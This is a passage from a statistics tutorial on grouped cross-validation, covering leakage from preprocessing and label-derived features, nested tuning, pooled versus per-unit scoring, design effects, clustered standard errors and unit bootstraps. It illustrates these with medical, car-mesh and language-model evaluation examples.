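To get new partitions, the analyst has to shuffle the units. GroupKFold had no option for this until version 1.6 of the library, which added the setting shuffle=True. The setting replaces the largest-first rule: the code puts the units in random order and cuts the list into parts with nearly equal numbers of units, regardless of their size. (The reference page for scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* describes the row counts as balanced when shuffling is on, but the user guide and the code agree that they are balanced when it is off.)

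Seven units divide into three folds of three, two and two units. If the first fold gets A, B and C, it has 90 of the 140 rows, and the model tested on it trains on only 50. With hundreds of units of similar size, such imbalances are small. With few units, the analyst can draw more partitions than needed and discard those in which any fold exceeds a size limit. The analyst has to set the limit beforehand and can use row and class counts to decide which partitions to discard, but never the model's scores.

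StratifiedGroupKFold also has a shuffle setting, but it only changes the order of units whose class counts are equally uneven. In the seven-unit example, it could swap C with D, or E with F, and the partitions would hardly differ. Shuffling varies the partitions much more when each unit has a single class and the units are about the same size. In the Parkinson's voice data, 29 of the 32 people have six recordings each, all with one diagnosis, so shuffling can put those 29 in any order.

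The library's two built-in procedures for repeated cross-validation, RepeatedKFold and RepeatedStratifiedKFold, ignore the group key, so the analyst has to write a loop that calls a grouped splitter with a different random seed each time. LeaveOneGroupOut has only one possible partition, so repeating it shows only the effect of any randomness in training.

Repeating cross-validation with different partitions makes the result depend less on how the units happened to be split, but it adds no units. For the voice recordings, an average over ten partitions is much less arbitrary than any single result, but all ten use the same 32 people.

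### Fitting every step on the training units

Model training usually follows other steps that also learn from the data, and keeping units in separate folds is not enough if those steps have used all of it. Baygin and colleagues distinguish steps by whether they depend on the observed sample. Converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius uses a fixed formula, so the analyst can do it before making the folds. If a step's result would change with different patients in the dataset, the analyst must repeat it in each round, using only that round's training units.

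The simplest case is scaling each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which helps many models. The analyst should calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training units and apply them unchanged to the test units, and do the same with the values used to fill in missing measurements. Mistakes in these steps usually matter little, as Roth found, and are easy to avoid because scikit-learn's Pipeline can bundle the steps with the model and refit them in every fold.

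Scaling each patient's rows by that patient's own mean doesn't leak information across the split, because the mean uses no data from other patients. But it assumes that the model will have several rows from a new patient before it makes a prediction, so a clinic that scans each walk-in patient only once can't use it.

Feature selection uses the labels, so it can do far more damage, as it did with the gene-activity measurements in the Parkinson's audit. With thousands of candidate features, some will match the test labels by chance, and selecting features on all the data keeps them. The selection has to be repeated on the training data in each fold, and it will often choose different features.

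### A feature built from labels

Features calculated from labels are just as risky, and grouped folds don't prevent the problem. Korkmaz (2026) constructed an example in *bioLeak*, an R package for building and auditing splits. The simulated data had 40 people with three rows each. A hidden trait made some people more likely than others to have rows labelled as cases, and the three features were random noise. With five grouped folds of eight people each, a logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.54.

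Korkmaz then added a fourth feature, the share of each person's rows that were cases, calculated on the whole dataset before the split. The folds stayed the same, and AUROC rose to 0.92. (The second run also skipped filling in missing values and rescaling, but no values were missing and rescaling doesn't change the predictions of this kind of model.)

No person was on both sides of the split, but the test labels still reached the model through the new column. If a test person's share is 1, all three rows are cases, and if it is 0, none are. The column leaves the labels uncertain only for people with both kinds, because their three rows all have the same value. This kept the AUROC below 1.

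Calculating the share from the training units alone would not make the feature usable, because a test person has no rows in the training data. The share would be undefined for that person, just as it would be for a new patient in actual use. The feature might be legitimate at a clinic that follows known patients, if it used only results from earlier visits.

### Steps that create new rows

Oversampling adds rows of a rare class to give it more weight in training. The simplest version copies existing rows. If the analyst copies rows before assigning random folds, many test rows will have exact duplicates in the training data. Grouped folds keep the copies with their unit as long as they inherit its key, but the test folds then contain too many rows of the rare class, which raises the measured precision.

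Other oversampling methods create a new row by interpolating between two existing ones. If those two rows come from units B and G, the new row contains information about both units, so no group key can place it correctly. Oversampling therefore has to come after the split, on the training units only, and the test units should keep their natural mix of classes.

Augmentation creates altered versions of a row, such as a scan that has been flipped, cropped or brightened. Baygin and colleagues advise keeping a source record and everything derived from it in one group. If the group key comes from the file name and the software saves each altered scan under a new name, a scan and its altered versions can end up in different groups without any warning. Augmenting only the training rows, after the split, removes this risk. It also works for methods that blend two images, where each new image, like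 an interpolated row, comes from two source records.

### Steps that need held-out data of their own

Some steps need predictions on rows that the model was not trained on. The analyst can't use the outer test units for this, because any choice based on them would make the test score too optimistic, and has to hold out whole training units instead.

Early stopping ends training when the model's error on a validation set stops improving. If that set is a random tenth of the training rows, the network gets better at predicting a patient's validation rows as it memorises that patient. The error therefore keeps falling, and training continues, after the network has stopped improving on new patients. Sikha and colleagues avoided this in the femur study by validating on separate patients.

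A classification threshold is the cut-off above which the model's output counts as positive. Calibration adjusts the outputs so that, for example, about 80% of the rows given a probability of 80% are positive. Both depend on how reliable the model's outputs are, and models are usually more accurate and more confident on units in their training data.

The earlier blood-pressure model has an expected squared error of 1.125 for known patients and 2.0 for new ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range of ±2.08 around the prediction contains the true value for 95% of readings from known patients. An analyst who set the range using random validation rows would report ±2.08 as a 95% range, but it would contain the true value for only about 86% of readings from new patients. The correct 95% range for new patients is ±2.77.

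### Nested cross-validation

Most models have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty. Trying 20 settings and reporting the best cross-validation score gives an optimistic result, because the best setting scored well partly by chance on those test units. Nested cross-validation separates choosing the settings from scoring the model by running one cross-validation inside another.

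For each outer fold, the analyst sets its units aside and divides the remaining units into inner folds. The inner folds score every candidate setting. The analyst then trains a model with the best setting on all the outer training units and uses it once to predict the outer test units. With *Kₒ* outer folds, *Kᵢ* inner folds and *m* settings,

number of models = *Kₒ*(*Kᵢm* + 1).

Five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings require 505 models.

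Tuning may select different settings in different outer folds. Korkmaz tuned the penalty of a logistic regression on the 40 simulated people, without the leaky feature. The penalties selected in the three outer folds were 0.928, 0.838 and 0.003, and the average AUROC was 0.454. The features were noise, so no penalty was truly better than another and the selections were due to chance. A nested score evaluates the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. To get a model for use, the analyst can run the inner procedure once more on all the units. Korkmaz's package instead takes the median of the values selected in the outer folds.

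The inner folds need grouping as well. Random inner folds reward whatever setting is best at predicting new rows from familiar units. In the blood-pressure example, suppose the analyst is choosing between a nearest-neighbour rule and always predicting the mean:

| Candidate | Squared error with random inner folds | Squared error on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour rule | 1.125 | 3.125 |
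| Overall mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random inner folds select the nearest-neighbour rule, while grouped inner folds select the mean, which is a much better choice for new patients. In general, random inner folds favour settings that help a model memorise units, such as deeper trees, fewer neighbours, weaker penalties and longer training.

If the outer folds are grouped, the final score will still be valid, and the analyst will report an error of about 3.125, but the model will be worse than it had to be. A reader might conclude from the score that the features are worse than useless, when better settings were available.

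This mistake is easy to make in scikit-learn. When a parameter search runs inside a cross-validation function, a grouped inner splitter raises an error if it doesn't receive the group key. Replacing the splitter with cv=5 clears the error but produces inner folds that ignore the groups. The library can pass the key to the inner splitter through metadata routing, which the user has to switch on. Writing the outer loop by hand is often simpler.

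Nesting also leaves fewer units for training. With 100 units and five folds at each level, each inner model trains on 64 units. In the seven-unit example, holding out B leaves G as the only unit with positive rows, so no inner round can have positive rows in both its training and test sets.

### Pseudocode

The procedure below combines these steps. The group key may be one column or several keys merged into one.

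```
keys = group key of every row        # stop if any are missing

for seed in seeds:
    for train, test in grouped_folds(rows, keys, seed):
        assert keys[train] and keys[test] have no value in common

        for setting in settings:
            for fit, check in grouped_folds(train, keys[train], seed):
                assert keys[fit] and keys[check] have no value in common
                p = new_pipeline(setting)
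                p.learn(fit)         # scaling, selection, oversampling, model
                save p.predict(check)

        best = setting with the best score on its saved predictions
        cutoff = threshold chosen from the saved predictions of best
        p = new_pipeline(best)
        p.learn(train)
        store p.predict(test) and cutoff for this seed

    assert every row has exactly one stored prediction for this seed
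```

The number of training rounds can be one of the settings, so early stopping doesn't need another split. Calibration can use the same saved predictions used to choose the threshold.

The first two assertions catch any splitter that ignores the group key, including train_test_split and cv=5. They take almost no time to run, and they belong inside the loop because a correct outer split does not guarantee a correct inner one. They compare only the keys, so they would not have caught Korkmaz's leaky feature. To prevent that kind of leak, any feature that uses labels from more than one row has to be calculated inside the learn step, which has no access to the test labels.

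## Scoring and error bars when units differ in size

Once every row has an out-of-fold prediction, the analyst computes a score and estimates its uncertainty. Both depend on how the rows are spread over the units. If every patient has five scans, accuracy is the same whether the analyst averages over scans or over patients. In the Mercedes-Benz mesh study, the largest mesh has more than 5,000 times as many elements as the smallest, so averaging over elements could give a very different score from averaging over meshes.

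### The Mercedes-Benz meshes

Sprave and Drescher trained models to predict which elements of the 317 car-body meshes the expert had marked for rework. The meshes contain 1,667,719 elements, of which the expert marked 45,819, or 2.75%. The smallest mesh has 21 elements, the median mesh 1,984 and the largest 108,759. The expert marked 94% of the elements in one 64-element mesh and none in two others.

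Elements have different numbers of neighbours, but standard models need the same number of features for every row, so Sprave and Drescher summarised the neighbours. They measured seven properties of each element: its skewness, aspect ratio, warping and area, the angle between it and its neighbours, whether it is a triangle, and whether it lies on the edge of the part. They took the minimum, maximum and mean of each property for the element itself and for each of the four rings around it. This would give 105 features (7 × 3 × 5), but they report 84. Adding more rings did not improve the predictions.

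They randomly assigned whole meshes to ten folds and tested two models, a small neural network and ExtraTrees, which averages 100 decision trees built with partly random splits. Each model gives an element a score between 0 and 1 and flags it for rework if the score exceeds a threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraTrees | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
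| ExtraTrees | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| ExtraTrees | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Neural network | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

Neither model matches the 97.25% accuracy of always predicting "passed". At a threshold of 0.5, ExtraTrees found 77% of them, and about two of every three elements it flagged were ones the expert had passed. (The published shares of right and wrong predictions imply that the expert marked 3.00% of the elements. The text gives 2.75%.)

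Sprave and Drescher attribute much of the error to the labels, since the expert often marked sound elements to connect bad ones. They also showed the predictions to two groups of engineers. Experienced reviewers found the false alarms a hindrance. Novices followed the predictions, and the departments that had ordered the meshes accepted their work. The researchers could not publish detailed results of this trial.

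The scores in the table estimate performance on new meshes. The study did not include a run with random folds, so nobody knows how much leakage would have raised the scores if neighbouring elements had been on both sides of the split.

### Pooled, per-fold and per-mesh averages

Folds made of whole meshes can differ greatly in size. In Sprave and Drescher's ten-fold split, the fold with the largest mesh had at least 108,759 elements, while a fold of mostly small meshes could have far fewer. They therefore pooled the predictions from all ten folds and calculated each metric once.

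An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose one of ten meshes has 10,000 elements, and the model labels 95% of them correctly. The other nine have 100 elements each, and the model labels 60% of those correctly. The large mesh has its own fold, and the accuracies don't depend on the number of folds.

| Method | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over elements | (9,500 + 540) / 10,900 | 92.1% |
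| Average over meshes | (95 + 9 × 60) / 10 | 63.5% |
| Average over five folds | (95 + 4 × 60) / 5 | 67.0% |
| Average over two folds | (95 + 60) / 2 | 77.5% |

The pooled score estimates the share of all elements that the model will label correctly, so it helps predict how many corrections engineers will have to make. The average over meshes estimates how well the model will do on the next part, whatever its size. An engineer who needs every part to be usable should look at this average, and preferably also at the scores for individual meshes, which here would show that the model does badly on small parts.

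The average accuracy over folds changes with the number of folds, even though the predictions are the same. It equals the pooled accuracy if all folds have the same number of elements, and the average accuracy over meshes if each fold is a single mesh, but otherwise it has no clear meaning.

Rare labels cause problems for per-unit averages. Recall is undefined for the two car-body meshes without marked elements, and it can only be 0 or 100% for a mesh with one. Pooling avoids these problems but gives most of the weight to the meshes with the most marked elements.

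### Pooling can distort AUROC

Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is right, so predictions from different folds' models can be pooled. AUROC compares the scores of different rows, and after pooling, many of these comparisons are between rows scored by different models. If one fold's model gives higher scores overall, its rows rank higher for a reason unrelated to their labels.

The effect can be extreme when each fold is a single unit. Suppose five of ten patients are ill, and a model ignores the features and scores each patient with the share of ill patients in its training data. When an ill patient is held out, four of the nine training patients are ill, so the score is 0.44. When a well patient is held out, five of the nine are ill, so the score is 0.56. Every ill patient therefore ranks below every well one, and the pooled AUROC is 0. It should be 0.5, because the model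 gives all new patients the same score.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) reports this result for such a dummy model. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models trained on random data also had pooled AUROCs consistently below 0.5. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) states that pooling can also bias AUROC downwards with larger folds, though the bias is worst with one row per fold.

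Calculating AUROC within each fold and averaging removes this bias, but the result is unstable in small datasets and undefined for any fold with only one class. Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids both problems. For every pair of one positive and one negative row, the analyst trains a model without them and checks whether it scores the positive row higher, so both scores come from the same model. When rows are grouped by person, the analyst can hold out pairs of people instead. The Parkinson's voice recordings, with 24 ill people and 8 healthy ones, would need 24 × 8 = 192 models.

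For those recordings, Datta and Miranda Soberanis got a grouped AUROC that was 0.030 lower when pooled than when averaged over folds. Pooling bias may explain part of the difference. With random folds, which have a more even mix of classes, pooling lowered the score by only 0.007.

Pooling is safer when there are many units and each fold has a similar mix of classes, because the models then differ little. Each model in the mesh study trained on about 285 meshes, so the bias there is probably small.

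### The design effect

The usual standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent rows is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is too small when rows from the same unit tend to be right or wrong together. For units of *m* rows each, the variance has to be multiplied by the design effect mentioned earlier,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Here *r* is the intraclass correlation of the row scores, which record whether each prediction was right. It can differ from the intraclass correlation of the labels. In the four-patient table, for example, all of patient C's scans have the same label, but the model got three right and two wrong.

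Suppose five units have 45 rows each and *r* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.2 = 9.8, so the effective sample size of the 225 rows is 225/9.8, or about 23. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error rises from 2.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Collecting more rows from the same units would hardly help, because as *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of units divided by *r*, here 25.

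Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated datasets in which between 5 and 50 people each wrote about 30 texts. The classifier was right 90% of the time, and the intraclass correlation was about 0.11. A 95% interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. Anglin also calculated the expected margin of error for 400 labelled texts with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. It was 4.3 percentage points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50.

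For recall, only the positive rows count towards *n* and *m*. In the mesh study, recall depends on the 45,819 marked elements and how they are spread over the meshes.

When units differ in size, Anglin follows a standard survey textbook and substitutes the average size for *m*. This works if the sizes are similar but can fail badly if they are not. A unit of *m* rows contains *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of correlated rows, so large units contribute far more than their share. Adding up the pairs over all units gives the same formula with *m* replaced by

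Σ*mᵢ*² / Σ*mᵢ*,

where *mᵢ* is the size of unit *i*. This is the size of the unit that a randomly chosen row belongs to, on average.

In the ten-mesh example, the plain average mesh size is 1,090 but the row-weighted average is 9,183. With *r* = 0.1, the effective sample size is 99 using the plain average and 12 using the row-weighted average. For the car-body meshes, the plain average is about 5,260, and the row-weighted average is at least 11,700 based on the size of the largest mesh alone. If *r* were 0.1 there too, the 1.67 million elements would have an effective sample size of at most about 1,400.

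### Predicting the design effect in advance

The design effect can also help an analyst decide how many units to collect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested predictions based on it using a language model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Each template was a unit. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

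Qiu estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.74 from a separate set of questions. The formula then predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, but on held-out questions it grew by a factor of 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the draws of 100 used a large share of those available, which made their scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

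Intervals that treated the ten-by-ten problems as independent contained the correct score about half the time. Multiplying their width by 2.77 raised that share to at least 93%.

The intraclass correlation depends on the model as well as the data. Qiu also examined 129 systems that attempted the same 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. For most systems, the intraclass correlation within repositories was between 0.007 and 0.073. With 20 tasks per repository, those values give design effects of 1.1 and 2.4. An analyst can use an earlier model's value for planning but should estimate it again for the new model.

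### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error accounts for dependence within units without a separate estimate of *r*, and it allows units of different sizes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests of language models in which several questions share a passage of text. If *sᵢⱼ* is the score of row *j* in unit *i* and *s̄* is the mean over all *n* rows,

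clustered standard error = (1/*n*) √[ Σ*ᵢ* ( Σ*ⱼ* (*sᵢⱼ* − *s̄*) )² ].

The analyst adds up the deviations within each unit before squaring. These deviations tend to cancel if the unit's rows are independent, but they add up to a large sum if the model gets all the rows right or all of them wrong.

In the four-patient table, 13 of the 20 predictions from the grouped folds were correct, a mean of 0.65. At that rate, each patient would have 3.25 correct out of five.

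| Patient | Correct | Sum of deviations | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.75 | 3.06 |
| B | 0 | −3.25 | 10.56 |
| C | 3 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| D | 5 | 1.75 | 3.06 |

The squares add up to 16.75. Their square root is 4.09, and dividing by 20 gives a standard error of 0.20. The usual formula gives 0.11. (Even 0.20 is unreliable with only four patients.)

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for real models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

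| Test | Questions | Units | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one, so it is about 9 for DROP and 1.2 for RACE-H. For MGSM it is 3.5. Since each MGSM problem has ten versions, this implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

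Clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many independent units is roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied that many tests are too small for this. In their simulations, with between 3 and 100 questions, clustered intervals contained the true score less often than they should have. A Bayesian model that gave each unit its own success rate produced intervals with the right coverage, but the comparison favoured it because the data were generated from the same model. On data that did not match its assumptions, its coverage was generally no lower than that of the intervals based on the theorem.

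Having many rows does not help if one unit contains most of them. In the ten-mesh example, the pooled accuracy is 92.1% with a clustered standard error of 2.8 percentage points. That is ten times the usual standard error but still much too small. The large mesh has 92% of the elements, so the pooled mean is close to that mesh's own accuracy, and the mesh's deviation from the mean looks small. If the next large mesh scored 60%, the pooled accuracy would fall to 60%.

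### Resampling whole units

The formulas above apply to simple averages such as accuracy. F1 and AUROC are not averages over rows, so analysts often use a bootstrap for them. The unit bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw units at random with replacement until the sample has as many units as the original data. Some units will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the rows of every unit drawn, with their out-of-fold predictions.
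3. Recalculate the metric.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling rows treats them as independent and usually makes the interval too narrow. For example, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, has 200 research contexts, each with four proposals that form six pairs for comparison, or 1,200 pairs in total. Resampling contexts gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling pairs. The ranking of the four reported models was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so it did not depend on which unit was resampled.

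The unit bootstrap also shows when one unit dominates the score. In the ten-mesh example, 35% of resamples leave out the large mesh, and accuracy in those resamples is 60%. The bootstrap's 95% interval runs from 60% to 94%, while the interval from the clustered standard error is roughly 87% to 98%.

A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the rows within each unit drawn, which makes the intervals wider. Anglin compared it with the ordinary unit bootstrap after adding one invented person, with one right and one wrong prediction, to stabilise the results. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from the ordinary version contained the true value 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical version. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary, and Anglin recommends the ordinary version.

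Both versions keep the trained models fixed, so they leave out the effect of which units were used for training, just as the interval in the femur study does.

### Comparing two models

Some units are harder than others for every model. When two models have predicted the same units, subtracting one model's score from the other's within each unit can remove this shared variation. The invented example below has five meshes of equal size.

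| Mesh | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 92% | 3 |
| 2 | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| 4 | 88% | 87% | 1 |
| 5 | 72% | 68% | 4 |
| Mean | 79% | 76% | 3 |

Model A is better on all five meshes, by 3 points on average. The five differences vary much less than the scores do, and their mean has a standard error of only 0.7 points. The standard errors of the two models' means are 6.1 and 6.7 points. Treating those means as independent would give a standard error of √(6.1² + 6.7²), or about 9 points, for the difference, and a difference of 3 points would look like chance.

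If units differ in size, the analyst can compare two models by putting the difference between their scores on each row into the clustered formula in place of the score, as Miller does. For F1 or AUROC, the analyst can bootstrap units, calculating both models' scores on the same resampled units each time and recording the difference. Software for these comparisons is becoming easier to find. *evalci* (2026), for example, describes a Python library that works from a table of scored items.

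Both models in a comparison should use the same folds. Otherwise, part of the difference in their scores may come from one model having better training units for a particular test unit.

### The corrected resampled t-test

Analysts often compare two models using only their scores on each fold, repeated over several partitions. An ordinary t-test treats the score differences as independent, but the training sets overlap heavily. With five folds, any two training sets from the same partition share most of their units. Repeating cross-validation with new partitions adds no units but makes the test result look increasingly certain.

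Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003, which Datta and Miranda Soberanis used in their Parkinson's study. For *J* differences with mean *d̄* and variance *s²*,

*t* = *d̄* / √[ (1/*J* + *n*ₜₑₛₜ/*n*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ) *s²* ].

The ordinary test has only 1/*J* in the inner bracket. This test adds the ratio of test data to training data, which is 1/4 for five equal folds and stays the same however often the analyst repeats the procedure. The analyst then compares the result with a t-distribution with *J* − 1 degrees of freedom.

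Suppose ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation give 50 differences in AUROC with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The ordinary test gives *t* = 0.03/(0.05 × √0.02), or 4.2, which is strong evidence of a difference. The corrected test gives 0.03/(0.05 × √0.27), or 1.2, which is below the 2.0 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Roth tested intervals based on fold scores on up to 1,850 public datasets, using ordinary random folds. Roth computed each interval by cross-validation on half of a dataset, then checked whether it contained the AUROC measured on the other half. The most common 95% interval, which divides the standard deviation of five fold scores by √5 and multiplies by 1.96, contained that AUROC only 55% of the time. In a second comparison, the Nadeau–Bengio correction reached about 76%. Roth recommends using the standard deviation of the fold scores without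 dividing it, which reached 87%.

These figures probably make all the methods look worse than they are, because the AUROC on the other half is also an estimate. If it is as uncertain as the cross-validation score, even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, the common interval is still far too narrow, but the corrected one is close to the right width.

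Datta and Miranda Soberanis applied both the correction and a paired unit bootstrap to the gap between random and grouped folds on the voice recordings. With the correction, the 95% interval for the fold-averaged gap ran from −0.021 to 0.371, about 1.6 times as wide as the bootstrap interval for the pooled gap. The bootstrap interval is narrower partly because it compares two predictions for the same recordings, which removes differences between people that affect both. It may also be too narrow, because the bootstrap keeps the trained models fixed.

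## When there are only a few units

Some datasets will never have more than five, ten or twenty units. The grouped score then varies a lot from one sample of units to the next, while the random-fold score varies much less. Grouped folds are still the right choice if the model will be used on new units, because random folds estimate the wrong value.

### Bias and variance with five, ten and twenty units

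The earlier blood-pressure model shows how large each problem is. Suppose each patient has ten readings, and the patient effects and the noise are normally distributed, again with variance 1. As before, the learner predicts the patient's average for a known patient and the overall mean for a new one. Random folds put two of each patient's readings in each of five folds, leaving eight for training.

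| Patients | True error on a new patient | Random folds: average (standard deviation) | Leave-one-patient-out: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.22 | 1.13 (0.24) | 2.28 (0.99) |
| 10 | 2.11 | 1.13 (0.17) | 2.12 (0.59) |
| 20 | 2.06 | 1.13 (0.12) | 2.06 (0.39) |

The true error is for a model trained on all the patients, and the standard deviations describe how much each score would vary over many datasets of that size. Adding patients makes the random-fold score more stable but leaves it at 1.13. Leave-one-patient-out is nearly right on average, but a study of five patients could easily get a score of 1.3 or 3.3. Data from five patients give little information about how much patients differ, and random folds don't reveal this because they never test the model on a patient it wasn't trained on.

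With five patients, the cross-validation estimate has a root-mean-square error of about 1.1 with random folds and 1.0 with grouped folds. With twenty patients, the errors are 0.9 and 0.4. With only three, random folds have the smaller error, 1.3 against 1.7, but they nearly always make the model look better than it is, and the small spread of the scores doesn't reveal this bias.

Statisticians disagree about whether to leave out one unit at a time. In the discussion by Little and colleagues, Gaël Varoquaux advises against it and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme under reasonable conditions on the model. The paper separates sampling variance, which comes from who happened to be in the study, from split noise, which comes from the random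 assignment to folds. Repeating cross-validation with new partitions reduces only the split noise, and leave-one-out has none because only one partition is possible.

The proof assumes independent observations, so it applies to units and not to the rows within them. With few units, the two recommendations nearly coincide anyway, because holding out one unit means holding out 20% of five units or 10% of ten.

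### Mesh rules learned from five and ten structures

An early machine-learning problem in engineering had only five units. Before analysing the stresses in a structure, an engineer has to decide how many mesh elements to place along each edge. Too many waste computing time, and too few make the results inaccurate. Imperial College London's *Learning rules for finite element mesh design* describes a dataset of structures for which experts had chosen these numbers. Each edge is a row, its number of elements is the label, and each structure is a unit.

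The learning programs used inductive logic programming, which produces logical rules. These rules can refer to geometric relations between parts of a structure, which are hard to express in an ordinary table of features. They also give a model more ways to use what it learned from structures already seen in training. For instance, if an expert gave matching edges of a part the same number of elements, random folds could put one edge in the training set and its counterpart in the test set.

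Dolšak, Bratko and Jezernik (1998), in *Knowledge base for finite-element mesh design learned by inductive logic programming*, used ten structures. They tried several learning systems and chose CLAUDIEN to construct the mesh design rules. They concluded that the rules captured the design patterns well and were a solid basis for practical use. With so few structures, this conclusion depends heavily on how the rules are tested.

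Leaving out one of five structures may remove the only example of some shape, so the program can't learn a rule for it. An engineer with a sixth structure would face much the same problem, since the first five may not include its shapes. A low score would therefore be a fair indication that the program may do poorly on a new structure.

The program also has to learn the rules again for each held-out structure. If it instead just deleted the rules that depend on that structure from the finished set, the remaining rules would still come from a search that included it, which would tend to raise the score. The deletion could equally lower the score, because a new search might have found replacements for the deleted rules.

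Testing the finished rules on one new structure provides little evidence of how accurate they are on new structures in general. In an invented example, accuracy on ten held-out structures averages 60% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the rules then reach 85% on an eleventh.

The 85% is a single observation, so it is weak evidence that the grouped test was too harsh. If all eleven structures come from the same population and go through equivalent tests, the new one has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next structure is about 32% to 88%, which includes 85%. The 95% interval for the average over all structures is about 51% to 69%.

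### Do grouped folds underestimate performance?

Some researchers argue that small studies should report both scores because random folds overestimate performance and grouped folds underestimate it. Chopra, Moroni and colleagues (2021), in *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, call this the current best practice. They exposed 24 minipigs to one of four doses of radiation and took blood from each animal one, three and seven days later, giving 72 samples. Seven animals died, and the task was to predict from gene activity whether an animal would survive for 45 days.

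For the grouped test, the researchers trained on 22 animals and tested on the other two, in all 276 possible ways. For the random test, they held out six random samples, also 276 times. They tried many sets of genes with two kinds of classifier, and the random test gave accuracy equal to or higher than the grouped test every time. The best grouped accuracy with fewer than 100 genes was about 95%, from a support vector machine using nine genes. The researchers called the grouped figures conservative and biased downwards.

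The grouped score is slightly too low. Both tests train on 66 samples, but in the grouped test these come from 22 animals, while a model for actual use would learn from all 24. If the error due to limited training data is inversely proportional to the number of animals, it is about 9% larger with 22 than with 24.

Most of the gap arises because the held-out animals differ from the training animals, as the next minipig will too. This part of the gap would be a bias only if the held-out animals were more unusual than future ones.

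Reporting the random-fold and grouped scores as a range can mislead, because readers will assume the truth lies near the middle. In the table for five patients, the random-fold error averages 1.13 and the grouped error 2.28, but the true error is 2.22, which is 95% of the way to the grouped figure. The grouped score overestimates the error more when there are few folds, because each model trains on fewer units. With ten units, two folds would train each model on only five. Leaving out one unit at a time keeps the overestimate small.

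The minipig scores may even be too high. The researchers narrowed more than 10,000 genes to a series of smaller sets and tested classifiers on each set using the same 276 splits, so every animal appears to have influenced the choice of genes on which it was later tested. They also reported the set that scored best. Both steps push the scores up, and the published results do not show whether this outweighs the effect of training on two fewer animals.

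Chopra and colleagues cite Chaibub Neto and colleagues to support their claim about over- and underestimation, but Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend avoiding random splits for diagnostic models. Their remedy for underfitting with grouped splits was to recruit more people. The grouped score should be the main result, but a random-fold score can still be useful beside it as a measure of how much the model gains from having seen the same units in training.

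Testing every possible split shows how much the results depend on individual units. *S2 Heart Sound Detects Aortic Valve Calcification* did this for recordings of mouse hearts and found that accuracy varied with which mice were in the training set. But testing more splits does not add information about other animals. The minipig study's 276 splits produced 1,656 predictions, yet the share of deaths that the model detected still depends on seven animals, each of which contributes 14 percentage points.

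### AUROC and R-squared with few units

When every row of a unit has the same label, a fold with few units may contain only one class, and AUROC is then undefined. Of the 276 test sets of two minipigs, 136 contain only survivors and 21 contain only animals that died, so AUROC can't be computed individually for 57% of the test sets.

Chopra and colleagues pooled the predictions from all their splits. They could instead have calculated AUROC within each of the 119 pairs of one animal that survived and one that died, and averaged the results. This is leave-pair-out cross-validation applied to animals. O'Connell and Speiser find that leave-pair-out has the same advantage for AUROC that leave-one-out has for simple averages.

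Pooling predictions across folds is most misleading when each fold is a single unit. In the earlier example with five ill and five well patients, pooling gave an AUROC of 0 to a model that only predicted the share of ill patients in its training data. With *N* units, the two possible shares differ by only 1/(*N* − 1), but that is enough to rank every well patient above every ill one.

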